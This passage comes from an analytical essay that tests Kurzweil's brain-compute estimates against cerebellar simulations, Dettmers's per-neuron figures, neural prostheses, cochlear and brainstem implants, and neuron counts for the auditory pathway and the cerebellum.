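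Peak speed greatly overstates how much arithmetic the program did, however. A computer reaches it only if every processor calculates in every cycle, and this program spent 202 of its 578 seconds exchanging spikes. The K model has a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, so it updates each neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. If each update takes 23 operations, the earlier estimate for a Texas granule cell, that comes to 2.3 × 10^5 operations per neuron. If the program also did two operations at every synapse at every step, the average of 79 synapses per neuron would add 1.6 × 10^6. The real figure is therefore probably between 0.2 and 2 percent of the one based on peak speed.

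The table gives each simulation's peak-speed figure. For the original simulation, this figure counts processor cycles on one core. The card speeds for the 2013 and 2016 Japanese models are assumed values typical of the period.

| Simulation | Neurons | Peak speed of hardware (per second) | Seconds of computing per simulated second | Peak operations per neuron per simulated second | Multiple of 10^4 |
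| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, original | 12,000 | 3 × 10^9 | 0.8 | 2 × 10^5 | 20 |
| Texas, million cells | 1.05 million | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.8 | 2.7 × 10^6 | 270 |
| Batting model, 2013 | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1,600 |
| Four-GPU model, 2016 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1,600 |
| Cat-scale, 2019 | 1 billion | 3 × 10^15 | 1 | 3 × 10^6 | 300 |
| K computer, 2020 | 68.6 billion | 1.13 × 10^16 | 578 | 9.5 × 10^7 | 9,500 |

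The highest figure is nearly 500 times the lowest, although all six programs use similar simple neurons. Much of the difference arises because the programs can use only a small part of the hardware's speed. The million-cell model performs 23 operations per neuron a thousand times a second, or 2.3 × 10^4 operations per second per neuron, which is about twice Kurzweil's figure and less than 1 percent of the card's peak. The K model does at least ten times as much arithmetic per neuron because its time step is ten times shorter.

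The arithmetic is a better guide to how much work the model involves. But Kurzweil compared his brain estimates with the rated speeds of computers, and anyone running one of these programs has to buy a computer with the full rated speed, including the part the program can't use. By rated speed, every simulation in the table requires more than 10^4 per neuron.

Better programming can close some of the gap. *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* describes a rewritten version of a published cerebellar model that runs about 100 times faster than the original. Part of the speedup comes from the change of hardware, but the simulated network is essentially the same.

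The compute needed per neuron also depends on the type of tissue. Igarashi and colleagues used the K computer and the same software to simulate 6 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex with 24.5 trillion synapses. Based on figures from Yamaura and colleagues, this simulation used about 4.6 × 10^8 peak operations per neuron, nearly five times as many as in the cerebellum. Cortical neurons have far more synapses than granule cells, so a per-neuron estimate based on the cerebellum is probably too low for them.

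### Whether size brought more function

Unlike the 12,000-cell model, the human-scale model can't learn, because its software had no rule for changing the strength of synapses.

Yamaura and colleagues tested the simulation on the optokinetic response, a reflex that turns the eyes to follow a slowly moving scene. They gave it an input signal that rose and fell like the speed of the scene. As the signal rose, the Purkinje cells fired less and the output cells fired more. The Purkinje cells' firing rate varied between about 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range recorded in rabbits, monkeys, cats and mice.

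This is a modest test. Cerebellum researchers are most interested in the reflex's improvement with training in animals, but the simulation left out both this learning and the error signal that drives it. Every square millimetre of the model also follows the same statistical wiring plan, so simulating a thousandth of the cells would presumably have given much the same result.

The simulated Golgi cells also fired too rarely at rest, once every ten seconds compared with 2 to 25 times a second in animals. When it received strong input, the simulation still produced the changing patterns of granule-cell activity that depend on Golgi cells. The Purkinje cells fired 55 times a second at rest, close to the rate in rodents.

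The simulation's size also made learning impractical to study. It ran 578 times slower than real time, so an hour of training would take 24 days to simulate. Gosui and Yamazaki could simulate five days of eye-movement training because their model had a million neurons and ran in real time.

The evidence from blinking is also limited. The million-cell version's only clear gain was better learning at the one-second interval, and it learned nothing at 1.5 seconds. The timing of its blinks did not improve, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that they might be missing some feature of the wiring.

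Nobody at Texas has compared a series of network sizes, because each change of size means laboriously retuning the parameters, as Hausknecht and colleagues explain. So although Kurzweil was right that adding cells is easy, a larger network doesn't automatically work.

### Control and machine-learning tests

Hausknecht and colleagues tried the million-cell version on new tasks without changing its internal settings. The group had built the model to explain blinking, so new tasks are a much better test of Kurzweil's premise that the simulation does what the cerebellum does.

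The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. One set of Purkinje and output cells pushed the cart left and another pushed it right, and both sets received input from the same granule cells. In Li and colleagues' early trials, the simulation received an error signal only once it was too late to save the pole. It learned to balance the pole by the third attempt, then lost the skill. Because it received no error signals while it succeeded, it unlearned its response, just as it unlearns a blink when the puffs stop.

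This problem was solved by sending frequent small error signals, which became more likely the further the pole leaned. In the later experiments, the simulation balanced the pole for a million time steps, about 16 minutes, after at most eight attempts, while Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, needed nearly a thousand attempts. Hausknecht and colleagues note that Q-learning is far from the best such method, and that their error signals made the task easier.

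The simulation also learned to control the speed of a simulated car with the accelerator and brake. It did better than a conventional controller that adjusted its own settings for the first 400 episodes, but after that the controller did better. A controller tuned in advance did better than the simulation throughout.

The simulation failed when the error signal came late. A simulated robot had to lean forward just before a heavy ball hit it, then straighten up. When the error signal was based on the posture of a known solution, the robot stayed on its feet in 68 percent of trials. When the signal came from the robot's own motion sensors, which took 250 milliseconds to register the impact, it fell every time. The simulation learned to predict the error but couldn't move its response early enough to prevent it. Hausknecht and colleagues connect this with the idea that the basal ganglia, another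 group of brain structures, handle learning from delayed rewards. If so, the real cerebellum may have the same limitation.

The simulation learned every logical function of two inputs, including "one or the other but not both", which a perceptron can't learn from the raw inputs. The granule cells' recoding makes this possible, as Marr and Albus's theory would predict. But the simulation responded almost as strongly to three signals in the wrong order as in the right one.

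The last task was to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Hausknecht and colleagues trained ten copies of the simulation, one for each digit, on 1,000 images each. Together, the copies identified 80 percent of 150 test images correctly, and the right digit was among their top two choices for 91 percent. A one-layer artificial neural network identifies 88 percent correctly.

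The simulation used over seven million times as much arithmetic as the one-layer network, for a slightly worse score. At 2.4 × 10^10 operations per simulated second, ten copies that each process an image for half a second need 1.2 × 10^11 operations. The one-layer network multiplies 784 pixel values by ten sets of weights and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations. Reading digits isn't the cerebellum's job, so this ratio can't be applied to movement, but it shows that a simulation can use far more computation than its task requires.

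### More detail in each neuron

All the simulations in the table use single-point neurons. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the currents through its channels, which also requires shorter time steps. *Cellular-resolution mapping uncovers spatial adaptive filtering at the rat cerebellum input stage* describes one such model of the layer that contains the granule cells. The model has about 400,000 neurons and 2 million synapses, and it is updated every 0.025 milliseconds, or 40,000 times per simulated second. The researchers ran their largest simulations on a supercomputer.

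At that time step, a neuron with ten compartments that each took 100 operations to update would need 4 × 10^7 operations per second. This is 4,000 times Kurzweil's figure, and the increase comes from more arithmetic rather than unused hardware. Yamaura and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between simulating many simple neurons and simulating far fewer complicated ones.

In an essay on the brain and deep learning, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) objected that Kurzweil's estimate treats neurons as simple devices that add up inputs and fire. The branches of a real neuron's dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, and Dettmers argued that this makes a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network. He estimated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10^21 operations per second, a million times Kurzweil's cerebellar figure. He called this a lower bound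 because it left out processes such as protein signalling and changes in gene activity. He concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, writes out the multiplication behind this number:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 × 50 dendritic branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 1.075 × 10^21.

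This comes to about 1.25 × 10^10 operations per second for each neuron. Dettmers discusses Purkinje cells at length, giving them 100,000 synapses and about 1,000 dendrites each, but the formula doesn't use those values. It assigns 10,000 synapses to every neuron, including the 50 billion granule cells that the essay describes as having about 15 inputs each. This would imply a total of 8.6 × 10^14 synapses, 86 times the number Dettmers gives for an adult brain.

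His separate values for the two cell types show how much depends on the Purkinje cells:

| Cell type | Number of cells | Calculation for one cell | Operations per second, one cell | Operations per second, all cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granule | 5 × 10^10 | 200 × (15 × 5) × (3 × 4 × 5) | 9 × 10^5 | 4.5 × 10^16 |
| Purkinje | 10^8 | 200 × (100,000 × 5) × (10 × 1,000 × 5) | 5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^20 |

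With these values, the Purkinje cells would account for about half of his whole-brain figure, and the granule cells, though 500 times as numerous, for almost none of it. Simulating a granule cell would take 90 times Kurzweil's figure per neuron, while simulating a Purkinje cell would take 500 million times that figure.

Byrnes's main objection is that the formula multiplies synapses by branches when it should add them. A synapse's signal joins others on the way to the cell body rather than affecting each of the other branches separately and directly, so a program can calculate the total for each branch and pass it along. For the Purkinje cell above, this takes about 110,000 calculations per step instead of a billion. Simulations of branching neurons already work roughly this way.

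Byrnes objects to the treatment of time for a similar reason. The formula combines each of the last five time steps at a synapse with each of the last five at a branch, which multiplies the compute by 25. A program can instead store the neuron's current state and update it, as the Texas simulation does with its neurons' decaying conductances. Byrnes also notes that most synapses are inactive at any moment, which reduces the compute by perhaps another factor of ten.

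Altogether he thinks Dettmers's figure is about 50,000 times too high. He asks readers not to treat that figure divided by 50,000 as his own estimate, since he was only arguing against Dettmers's, and refers them to Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy instead. His objections to the formula are convincing, but his reply about proteins and genes, which he describes as a matter of intuition, is weaker.

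Dettmers also considered brain simulations poor evidence about AI because they reproduce the brain's activity without showing what that activity accomplishes. He suggested that a simulated visual system would be more informative if it did well on MNIST. The simulated cerebellum was able to do the MNIST task with point neurons, which have no dendritic branches, although it is not a visual system and its score was mediocre.

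Dettmers had not retracted the estimate by 2021. Byrnes quotes a comment in which Dettmers stood by the essay and said he believed human-level general AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". In December 2025 Dettmers published another essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, so he evidently still held the broader conclusion. That month, Byrnes added a note to his reply saying he no longer endorsed many details of its opening section but was more confident than ever in his criticism of the 10^21 figure.

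## Experiments that remove the tissue or replace it with a device

The people who build a simulation usually choose its inputs and decide how to score its outputs. They have less freedom with a device that replaces living tissue, because real neurons supply its inputs, including noise, and its outputs have to work on a real nervous system. If the designers have overlooked something the tissue does, the animal or patient has to manage without it.

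Researchers have tried replacing cerebellar tissue with a device, but only on a very small scale. Such devices are in everyday use for hearing, but they replace the ear and its nerve, not most of the pathway that Watts modelled.

### A device that learns to blink

Between 2011 and 2015, laboratories in Israel, Spain, Italy and Austria published several accounts of a device that learns to trigger blinks in an anaesthetized rat. An early one is *Behavioral rehabilitation of the eye closure reflex in senescent rats* (2011), by Robert Prueckl and colleagues. In *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (2014), Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues refer to Prueckl's work for the physiology of their experiment, so the two papers may well describe the same animal.

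The rat hears a burst of noise and, 300 milliseconds later, gets a puff of air near the eye. One electrode records from the pontine nucleus, which passes the sound signal to the cerebellum through mossy fibres. Another records from the inferior olive, where the puff triggers the climbing fibres. A third stimulates the facial nucleus, whose neurons close the eyelid. The anaesthetic prevents the rat from learning or blinking on its own, so the device causes every blink.

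The model that connects these electrodes is far simpler than the Texas simulation. When the device detects the noise, it starts a steadily falling signal that represents Purkinje cell activity. It multiplies this signal by a weight and triggers a blink when the product drops below a threshold. Only the weight changes with learning. It goes down when a puff follows the noise and up when the noise comes alone. In the published settings, the signal falls from 1 to 0.5 over 350 milliseconds and the threshold is 0.2. With the starting weight of 0.5, the product never gets below 0.25, so there is no blink. With a weight of 0.25, the product reaches 0.2 after 140 milliseconds.

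Herreros's team gave one rat 190 pairings of a noise and a puff, then 180 bursts of noise alone. The device triggered its first blink on trial 29 and its first well-timed one on trial 118. On average, the well-timed blinks started about 50 milliseconds before the puff. After the puffs stopped, the well-timed blinks disappeared within 30 trials and the late ones within about 100.

An earlier version of the model had controlled a robot, whose sensors gave it clean inputs. But in real signals, the olive also fires about once a second when there is no puff. Herreros and colleagues expected this background firing to prevent the earlier version from learning, so they set the learning rates to keep it from changing the weight on average.

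That solution works only while the background rate stays constant. At the calibrated rate of 1.14 false signals per second, a 0.3-second learning window contains about 0.34 false signals per trial, while the puff adds about 0.49 real ones. If the background rate rose to 1.5 per second, each trial would contain another 0.11 false signals, more than a fifth of the puff's contribution, and the device would begin to learn from noise.

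The background rose during training and fell during extinction, which would have helped produce the expected result. To measure this effect, the team ran 20,000 simulations with the timing of the olive signals shuffled. This drift in the background alone produced a few blinks, though clearly fewer than the rat's. In further simulations based on the recordings, recalibrating the model every 150 seconds removed this false learning.

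### Three rats and a chip

Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015), in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, put a similar model on a custom low-power chip and tested it in three rats. In one of them, rat 15, they recorded the response to the air puff from the trigeminal nucleus, an earlier stage of the pathway where the signal was easier to detect.

| | Rat 15 | Rat 20 | Rat 21 |
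| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise bursts detected | 71% | 40% | 55% |
| Puffs detected | 93% | 29% | 43% |
| Trial of first blink | 53 | 56 | 17 |
| Blink rate in last third of training | 45.2% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Average start of blink after noise began | 313 ms | 342 ms | 169 ms |
| Last blink after puffs stopped | Trial 5 | Trial 17 | 10% blink rate in last third |

Rat 20, with the poorest detection, learned least. Rat 21 learned too fast and never fully unlearned because its device kept detecting puffs that hadn't happened.

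In rats 15 and 20, the average blink started after the puff began, too late to protect the eye. Healthy animals start blinking 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff. Hogri's team attributes the late blinks to a missing delay. In an animal, the output nucleus takes some tens of milliseconds to inhibit the olive, and this delay makes the learned blink start earlier. With the chip, electrical interference from the stimulating electrode blocked the olive signal immediately, replacing the delayed inhibition.

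The team had also chosen learning rates that would produce blinks within 60 trials, whereas rats normally need 300 to 500. The chip controlled only whether and when the rat blinked. It sent the same burst of pulses each time, so it couldn't vary how far or how fast the eyelid closed. The rat's cerebellum was still in place, silenced by a drug that also reduced activity in the rest of the brain. The experiments therefore tested the model's handling of real inputs much more thoroughly than its output. Hogri and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that the model learns the way a cerebellum does.

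The chip used analogue circuits for much of its processing, but we can estimate what a digital version would need. The laboratory recorded four channels at 15,000 samples per second. At 20 operations per sample, detecting the noise and the puff takes 1.2 × 10^6 operations per second. The cerebellar model, at 20 operations every two milliseconds, takes 10^4 operations per second. Kurzweil's figure for the Texas simulation was 10^8, ten thousand times as much. The Texas program reproduces more of the animal's behaviour, including faster relearning and the effects of simulated lesions, but most of its computation is unnecessary for learning to blink at roughly the right time.

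A group at City University of Hong Kong has since built a device closer to the Texas program. Xu, Xiao and colleagues introduced the approach in *Real-time cerebellar neuroprosthetic system based on a spiking neural network model* (2018). A doctoral thesis from the university, *Study on Microcircuitry of the Cerebellum and Its Computation* (2019), describes a version with about 10,000 simulated neurons, the number in Kurzweil's estimate, on a reprogrammable chip. When connected to anaesthetized rats, this version learned to produce blinks at several intervals, and both its firing patterns and its blinks resembled those of animals.

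The thesis also reports a connection that runs from the cerebellum's output nucleus back to the pontine nucleus. Blocking it slowed blink learning in animals, and exciting it sped up learning. The 2014 and 2015 devices lack this loop because they send nothing back to the pontine nucleus, and their success at producing blinks did not reveal that it existed.

A device can also be built without a theory of how the region works. Theodore Berger's group recorded the signals entering and leaving part of the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory, while rats did a task they had already learned. The group fitted equations relating the two sets of signals and later used them to supply the missing output. This method requires recordings made before the damage, and the resulting device can't learn anything new. Hogri's team compares its effect to a kind of amnesia in which an animal keeps old memories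 but can't form new ones. The team compares the cerebellar chip to another kind, because an animal with the chip can learn but has lost whatever the tissue had stored.

More recent work has moved toward treating a damaged cerebellum instead of replacing it. In *Real‐time field‐programmable gate array‐based closed‐loop deep brain stimulation*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) stimulated the deep cerebellar nuclei of mice with a genetic movement disorder. This improved the mice's movement, but their own brains still did the rest of the computation.

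### What a cochlear implant leaves to the brain

A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the auditory nerve directly. More than a million are in use, according to *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (Banerjee, Saddler and colleagues, 2025). The processor splits sound into one frequency band per electrode and measures how the loudness of each band rises and falls. It then compresses the result into the narrow range the nerve can handle and uses it to set the strength of a train of electrical pulses.

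With 22 electrodes, 16,000 samples per second and the 20 operations per sample assumed earlier for Watts's cochlea, this takes only about 7 × 10^6 operations per second. The same 20 operations per sample gave 10^9 operations per second for one ear of Watts's model, which had far more channels and a higher sampling rate.

Even so, the best users can hold a conversation by telephone, where they can't read lips. The review *State-of-the-Art on the Impact of Bimodal Acoustic Stimulation on Speech Perception* summarizes a trial by Kelsall and colleagues of 100 adults who had got little help from hearing aids. A year after surgery, their average scores had risen by 51 percentage points for single words in quiet and 32 points for sentences in noise.

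However, understanding speech in quiet is an easy test. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues reduced speech to four bands of noise that kept only the rise and fall of loudness in each band, and people with normal hearing still understood most of it after some practice. The missing detail matters when there is background noise. Banerjee's team trained one neural network on simulated implant signals and another on simulated signals from a healthy ear. To get half the words right, the implant network needed the speech to be about 8 decibels louder relative to the noise than the healthy-ear network did. Only the best human implant users came close to the implant network's scores.

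Implant users have more trouble locating sounds. Current implants discard most of the fine timing that carries the interaural time difference. People with an implant in each ear do better than people with one, but they are typically off by 20 to 30 degrees in loudspeaker tests, compared with well under 10 for people with normal hearing. Many users also find it hard to follow a melody. A test that used only sentences in a quiet room would miss these problems and could easily make it look as if the implant had restored hearing.

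Much of an implant's success depends on the listener's brain. Speech scores usually improve for months or years after the operation, although the implant does much the same processing throughout. *Systematic Review of Auditory Training Outcomes in Adult Cochlear Implant Recipients* covers 23 studies of listening practice, 19 of which found a significant improvement. How well the neural networks recognized words also depended heavily on how completely they had adapted to implant signals, and less on the other factors that Banerjee and colleagues varied.

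A processor that does 10^7 operations per second can restore conversation because it passes its results to an intact auditory system. Its computing load is therefore evidence only about the part of the ear's work that speech requires.

### Implants in the brainstem

Some people have no working auditory nerve, most often because of tumours caused by the genetic disorder neurofibromatosis type 2. Surgeons can give them an auditory brainstem implant, whose electrodes sit on the cochlear nucleus. This implant is much rarer than the cochlear implant, with fewer than 2,000 recipients worldwide, and usually works much less well.

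*Audiologic Outcomes with Auditory Brainstem Implantation* (Bennion, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 patients from one American hospital. All 16 could hear sounds through the implant, and 14 could tell some speech patterns apart, in some cases only with the help of lip-reading. Ten used the device every day. The six who did not use it daily still had hearing in the other ear.

Two patients did exceptionally well. One understood 57 percent of test sentences by sound alone and 86 percent when also able to see the speaker. The other, who uses an implant on each side, reached 92 percent by sound alone. The testers read the sentences aloud instead of playing a standard recording, which makes these scores harder to compare with results from other hospitals. Bennion and colleagues note that most people with brainstem implants still rely mainly on lip-reading, sign language or speech-recognition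 software.

The poorer results may partly reflect missing computation, since the implant bypasses one more stage of the pathway, but there are also more ordinary causes. *Ten-year follow-up of auditory brainstem implants* (Veronese, Cambiaghi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a major limit is how many electrodes produce any sensation of sound, and that surgeons find it hard to fit the electrode pad snugly against the nucleus. The tumour or its removal may also have damaged the tissue.

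Neither implant replaces the cochlear nucleus or the superior olive, and both need those regions to be present. So no one has tested the stages that Watts's model adds beyond an artificial ear by replacing the tissue with a device. Those stages include the comparison of signals from the two ears, on which Kurzweil's auditory estimate is based.

### People born without a cerebellum

A few people are born with no cerebellum, or almost none. In 1831 the French physician Combettes described a girl without a cerebellum who had died at eleven. She had weak legs, often fell, and spoke unclearly.

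Doctors using modern scans have found living people with no cerebellum. In 2015, Yu and colleagues reported on a 24-year-old Chinese woman who had gone to hospital with dizziness. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, her speech had been hard to understand until she was six, and she had never run or jumped. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she was married and had a daughter. Jonathan Keleher, an American whose case drew press attention the same year, lived independently and had an office job. He lacked the balance to ride a bicycle, and people had to teach him social and emotional skills that others pick up without instruction.

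Stories also circulated for decades of people who had moved normally without a cerebellum. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein reviewed the original reports in 1994 and found no good evidence for them. Where the records were adequate, the person had developed slowly and moved poorly. His argument seems sound, since a post-mortem can show that a cerebellum was missing but not how well the person had moved. It doesn't establish how mild the effects can be, though. Some patients keep a remnant of tissue that may still work, and people born without a cerebellum have all of childhood to develop other ways of moving.

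Damage later in life is often harder to overcome. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* reports that patients have poor balance, a staggering walk and reaching movements that miss and oscillate, and that rehabilitation often fails to improve these symptoms. Patients can still correct a movement while making it, but they have trouble adapting to a new, predictable demand.

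In mice, too, losing cerebellar function impairs adaptation more than ordinary movement. *Roles for cerebellum and subsumption architecture in central pattern generation* cites experiments in which mice without a working cerebellum moved their legs almost normally but couldn't keep their heads and tails steady. Other experiments found that mice need the cerebellum to adjust to a treadmill with two belts running at different speeds, so a test of ordinary walking would have missed much of the loss.

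Blink learning is very sensitive to cerebellar damage, which makes it a good test of whether a cerebellum is working. Irene Daum and colleagues found in 1993 that patients with such damage acquired few learned blinks, although they still blinked at the puff. But blink learning has the opposite weakness, because hardly anyone would notice losing the ability to blink at a tone, whereas the falls, slurred speech and late walking affect a person's whole life. *Information Processing in the Cerebellum* (Houghton, Isope and colleagues, 2021) also adds thought, emotion and the control of internal organs to the still-growing list of cerebellar functions.

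A blink circuit is only one small module with one output. Blinking may still be a good model task if, as Mauk's group argues, the cerebellum has a single function. *Consensus Paper* (Kakei, Bostan and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by specialists in cerebellar models, similarly suggests that common operations may underlie the cerebellum's motor and non-motor functions. Herreros's team thinks its device could be adapted to other reflexes, but acknowledges that it doesn't address how modules interact, which would require many such devices, connected and synchronized. Nobody has built two that work together, so every estimate based on blinking omits the computation needed to coordinate them.

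## What share of the brain each model stands for

To scale up to the whole brain, Kurzweil multiplies the compute of the hearing model by a thousand and that of the Texas simulation by ten million. These multipliers are easier to check than the models' compute because anatomists have counted many of the cells. To separate errors in the multipliers from errors in the regional compute, the calculations below use Kurzweil's regional estimates of 10^11 calculations per second for locating sounds and 10^8 for the patch of cerebellum.

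The brain's total number of neurons is the smallest problem in these estimates. Kurzweil used the conventional round figure of 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, questioned that figure using a method that dissolves brain tissue and counts the cell nuclei. The usual figure is now about 86 billion, only 14 percent lower.

### The superior olive

Kurzweil attributes sound localization to "auditory cortex regions" that hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. But the stages of Watts's model that he describes in his next chapter run from the cochlea, which is outside the brain, to the inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, and none of them is in the cortex.

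The narrowest reasonable choice of region is the superior olive, where the brain first compares signals from the two ears. Mansour and Kulesza (2021, *Distribution of Glutamatergic and Glycinergic Inputs onto Human Auditory Coincidence Detector Neurons*) give about 15,000 neurons for its medial nucleus, which detects time differences. Kulesza and Grothe (2015, *Yes, there is a medial nucleus of the trapezoid body in humans*) give 5,600 for the lateral nucleus, which compares loudness, and another 3,600 for the nucleus of the trapezoid body, which converts the signal from the opposite ear into the inhibition needed for that comparison.

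That makes 24,200 neurons. These appear to be counts for one side of the brain, so the two sides together have about 48,400, or one in every 1.8 million of the brain's neurons. The whole-brain figure becomes

10^11 cps × (8.6 × 10^10 ÷ 48,400) ≈ 1.8 × 10^17 cps,

about 1,800 times Kurzweil's result. Strictly, only about three quarters of the operations in the earlier breakdown of Watts's method belong to the superior olive, which would lower this to 1.3 × 10^17.

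Other anatomists have found fewer cells. Strominger and Hurwitz (1976), in *Anatomical aspects of the superior olivary complex*, counted an average of 11,428 cells in the adult medial nucleus (range 7,850 to 15,010) and 3,923 in the lateral nucleus. Hilbig and colleagues (2009) estimated 3,891 in the medial nucleus and 1,980 in the lateral, and found no nucleus of the trapezoid body. Their counts would raise the whole-brain figure to about 7 × 10^17.

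Anatomists have argued for about fifty years over whether people have a nucleus of the trapezoid body. Kulesza and Grothe report finding it in all 63 brainstems they examined, and note that the studies that missed it typically examined only every tenth or twentieth slice of tissue. However, in *Individual variability in the nuclei of the human superior olivary complex*, Farid, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025) report that the medial nucleus was the only one they could clearly identify in all 12 brains they studied, and its length ranged from 3.7 to 6.0 millimetres. The researchers suggest that people may also differ in how they locate sounds. There may therefore be no single correct count for the human superior olive, but published counts differ by a factor of about four, which is small compared with the effect of choosing a different region.

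### The other nuclei and the auditory cortex

Watts's model covers other parts of the auditory pathway besides the superior olive. Human neuron counts for the other auditory nuclei below the cortex are incomplete, so their total is an estimate. *Immunocytochemical profiles of inferior colliculus neurons in the rat* gives about 400,000 neurons for the human inferior colliculus, based on the brain of one five-month-old baby. The rat has nearly as many, about 350,000. In rats, the remaining auditory nuclei, from the cochlear nucleus to the thalamus, together have a little over a third as many neurons as the inferior colliculus.

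If the same proportion holds in people, and the figure of 400,000 covers only one side, the subcortical nuclei contain about 1.1 million neurons in total. This gives a whole-brain estimate of 7.8 × 10^15 cps. The 1.1 million is probably too low, because the auditory part of the thalamus is relatively much larger in people than in rats. With three million neurons, the whole-brain estimate would be 2.9 × 10^15 cps.

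The auditory cortex is far larger. Itoh, Konoike and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution*, estimate that it has about 103 million neurons, nearly a hundred times as many as all the nuclei below it. They did not count these cells. They started from work by Wong and colleagues in 2013, which found that the auditory cortex holds 0.7 percent of cortical neurons in both marmosets and rhesus monkeys. The human share should be smaller, because the prefrontal cortex takes up more of the human brain. Itoh's team therefore assumed that the auditory cortex is the same fraction, about 1 percent, of everything outside the prefrontal cortex in each species:

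16.34 × 10^9 cortical neurons × (1 − 0.377) × 0.01 ≈ 10^8.

This figure was accurate enough for comparing four species whose neuron counts differ enormously, but it could easily be too low for people if speech has enlarged the human auditory cortex.

Together, the auditory cortex and the subcortical nuclei have about 104 million neurons, or 0.12 percent of the brain's neurons, which lowers the whole-brain figure to 8.3 × 10^13 cps. Kurzweil's 0.1 percent is a good estimate of the auditory cortex's share, since 0.1 percent of his 10^11 neurons is 10^8, almost exactly the number Itoh's team arrived at years later. But he may have erred in applying this share to a model that mostly leaves out the cortex.

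If the model represents the auditory cortex and 10^11 is the right compute estimate for it, then 10^14 is an upper limit for the whole brain, as the words "at least" imply, and the true figure could be well below it. For example, some rough estimates give hearing about 7 percent of the cortex. That would be 1.1 billion neurons, or 1.3 percent of the brain, and the whole-brain figure would be 7.5 × 10^12. But if the model represents the brainstem and midbrain, its share is far smaller than 0.1 percent, and the whole-brain figure could exceed 10^14.

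### Which region fits the 10^11

Which neurons to count depends on what Watts meant his compute figure to cover. If it covers only the stages he had built, the matching neurons are those below the cortex, but if it covers everything a person does to locate a sound, the cortex should be counted too. Kurzweil's phrase, "human-level localization of sounds", fits the broader reading better because it describes an ability rather than a set of nuclei.

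Recordings of brain activity also suggest that the cortex does a great deal of sound processing after the brainstem's first pass. Itoh and colleagues note that signals get through the brainstem and midbrain in about 5 to 7 milliseconds, with little difference between people, apes and monkeys. They measured a later response, which marks when the auditory cortex registers the start of a sound. It peaked at about 40 milliseconds in marmosets, 50 in rhesus monkeys, 60 in a chimpanzee and 100 in people. The longer pathway in a larger brain could not explain the human delay, so they attribute it to longer processing in the cortex. A model that stops at the midbrain therefore leaves out the cortex, which has most of the pathway's neurons and accounts for most of its processing time.

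The 103 million neurons of the auditory cortex also help people follow speech and recognize a voice or a tune, and a program that only locates sounds does none of this. Dividing the program's compute by the whole auditory cortex's share of the brain therefore makes the whole-brain estimate too low. The right divisor is the share taken up by the part of the cortex that helps locate sounds, but nobody knows how large that part is.

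By contrast, scaling up from the superior olive gives a whole-brain figure of 10^17 cps, which is almost certainly too high. Dividing 10^11 cps among 48,400 neurons gives about two million calculations per second for each neuron, compared with 10^4 in the Texas simulation and about 1,000 if the model stands for the whole pathway including the cortex. Cells in the superior olive are unusually fast. Mansour and Kulesza describe how thick, heavily insulated fibres and giant synapses allow inhibitory signals to reach the medial nucleus before excitatory ones, even though the inhibitory signals cross an extra synapse. Most of the brain does not need to measure microseconds.

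The program's operations also do not correspond neatly to the neurons it replaces. The correlation method described earlier computes a sum for each of 141 delays in each of 500 channels, or 70,500 sums in total, while the medial nuclei on the two sides together have only about 30,000 neurons.

The subcortical total avoids some of these difficulties because it matches the stages that Watts's software covered. But using it still assumes that a pathway specialized for timing is typical of the brain. On the available evidence, the auditory model supports a range from roughly 10^14 to 10^16, and all of that spread comes from the choice of region.

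### Counting the cerebellum by neurons or by mass

The Texas simulation clearly represents a patch of cerebellum, but the cerebellum is so unlike the rest of the brain that its share of the brain depends on what one counts. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight partly for this kind of reason, citing the retina, which may differ too much from other brain tissue to be a good basis for scaling up.

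Kurzweil's multiplication combines two steps. The first scales the estimate from the patch to the whole cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons. At 10^4 cps per neuron, the total is 6.9 × 10^14 cps. The cerebellum's uniform wiring and the K computer's scaling results make this extrapolation fairly safe.

The second step scales the estimate from the cerebellum to the whole brain. The cerebellum has 80 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling by neuron count multiplies the estimate by 1.25, giving 8.6 × 10^14. Scaling by mass instead multiplies it by 10, giving 6.9 × 10^15, because the cerebellum makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass.

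When computing is divided by neuron count, the cerebellum gets four fifths of Kurzweil's estimate, and the cerebral cortex, with its 16 billion neurons, gets less than a fifth. Yet people born without a cerebellum can hold a job or raise a child, which would be unthinkable without a cerebral cortex. This is a good reason not to assign the same amount of computing to a tiny cerebellar granule cell and a large cortical neuron. It doesn't prove that the cortex computes more, since a region could do a lot of computing for abilities that people can manage without.

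### Counting by synapses

Synapses are one way to allow for the difference between cell types. A granule cell receives only a handful of inputs, whereas Kurzweil puts the average for a typical neuron at about 1,000. He also reports that the Texas simulation had 300,000 synapses, and he estimates 10^14 for the whole brain. His own numbers are therefore enough for the calculation:

10^8 cps ÷ (3 × 10^5 synapses) ≈ 330 cps per synapse

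330 cps per synapse × 10^14 synapses ≈ 3.3 × 10^16 cps.

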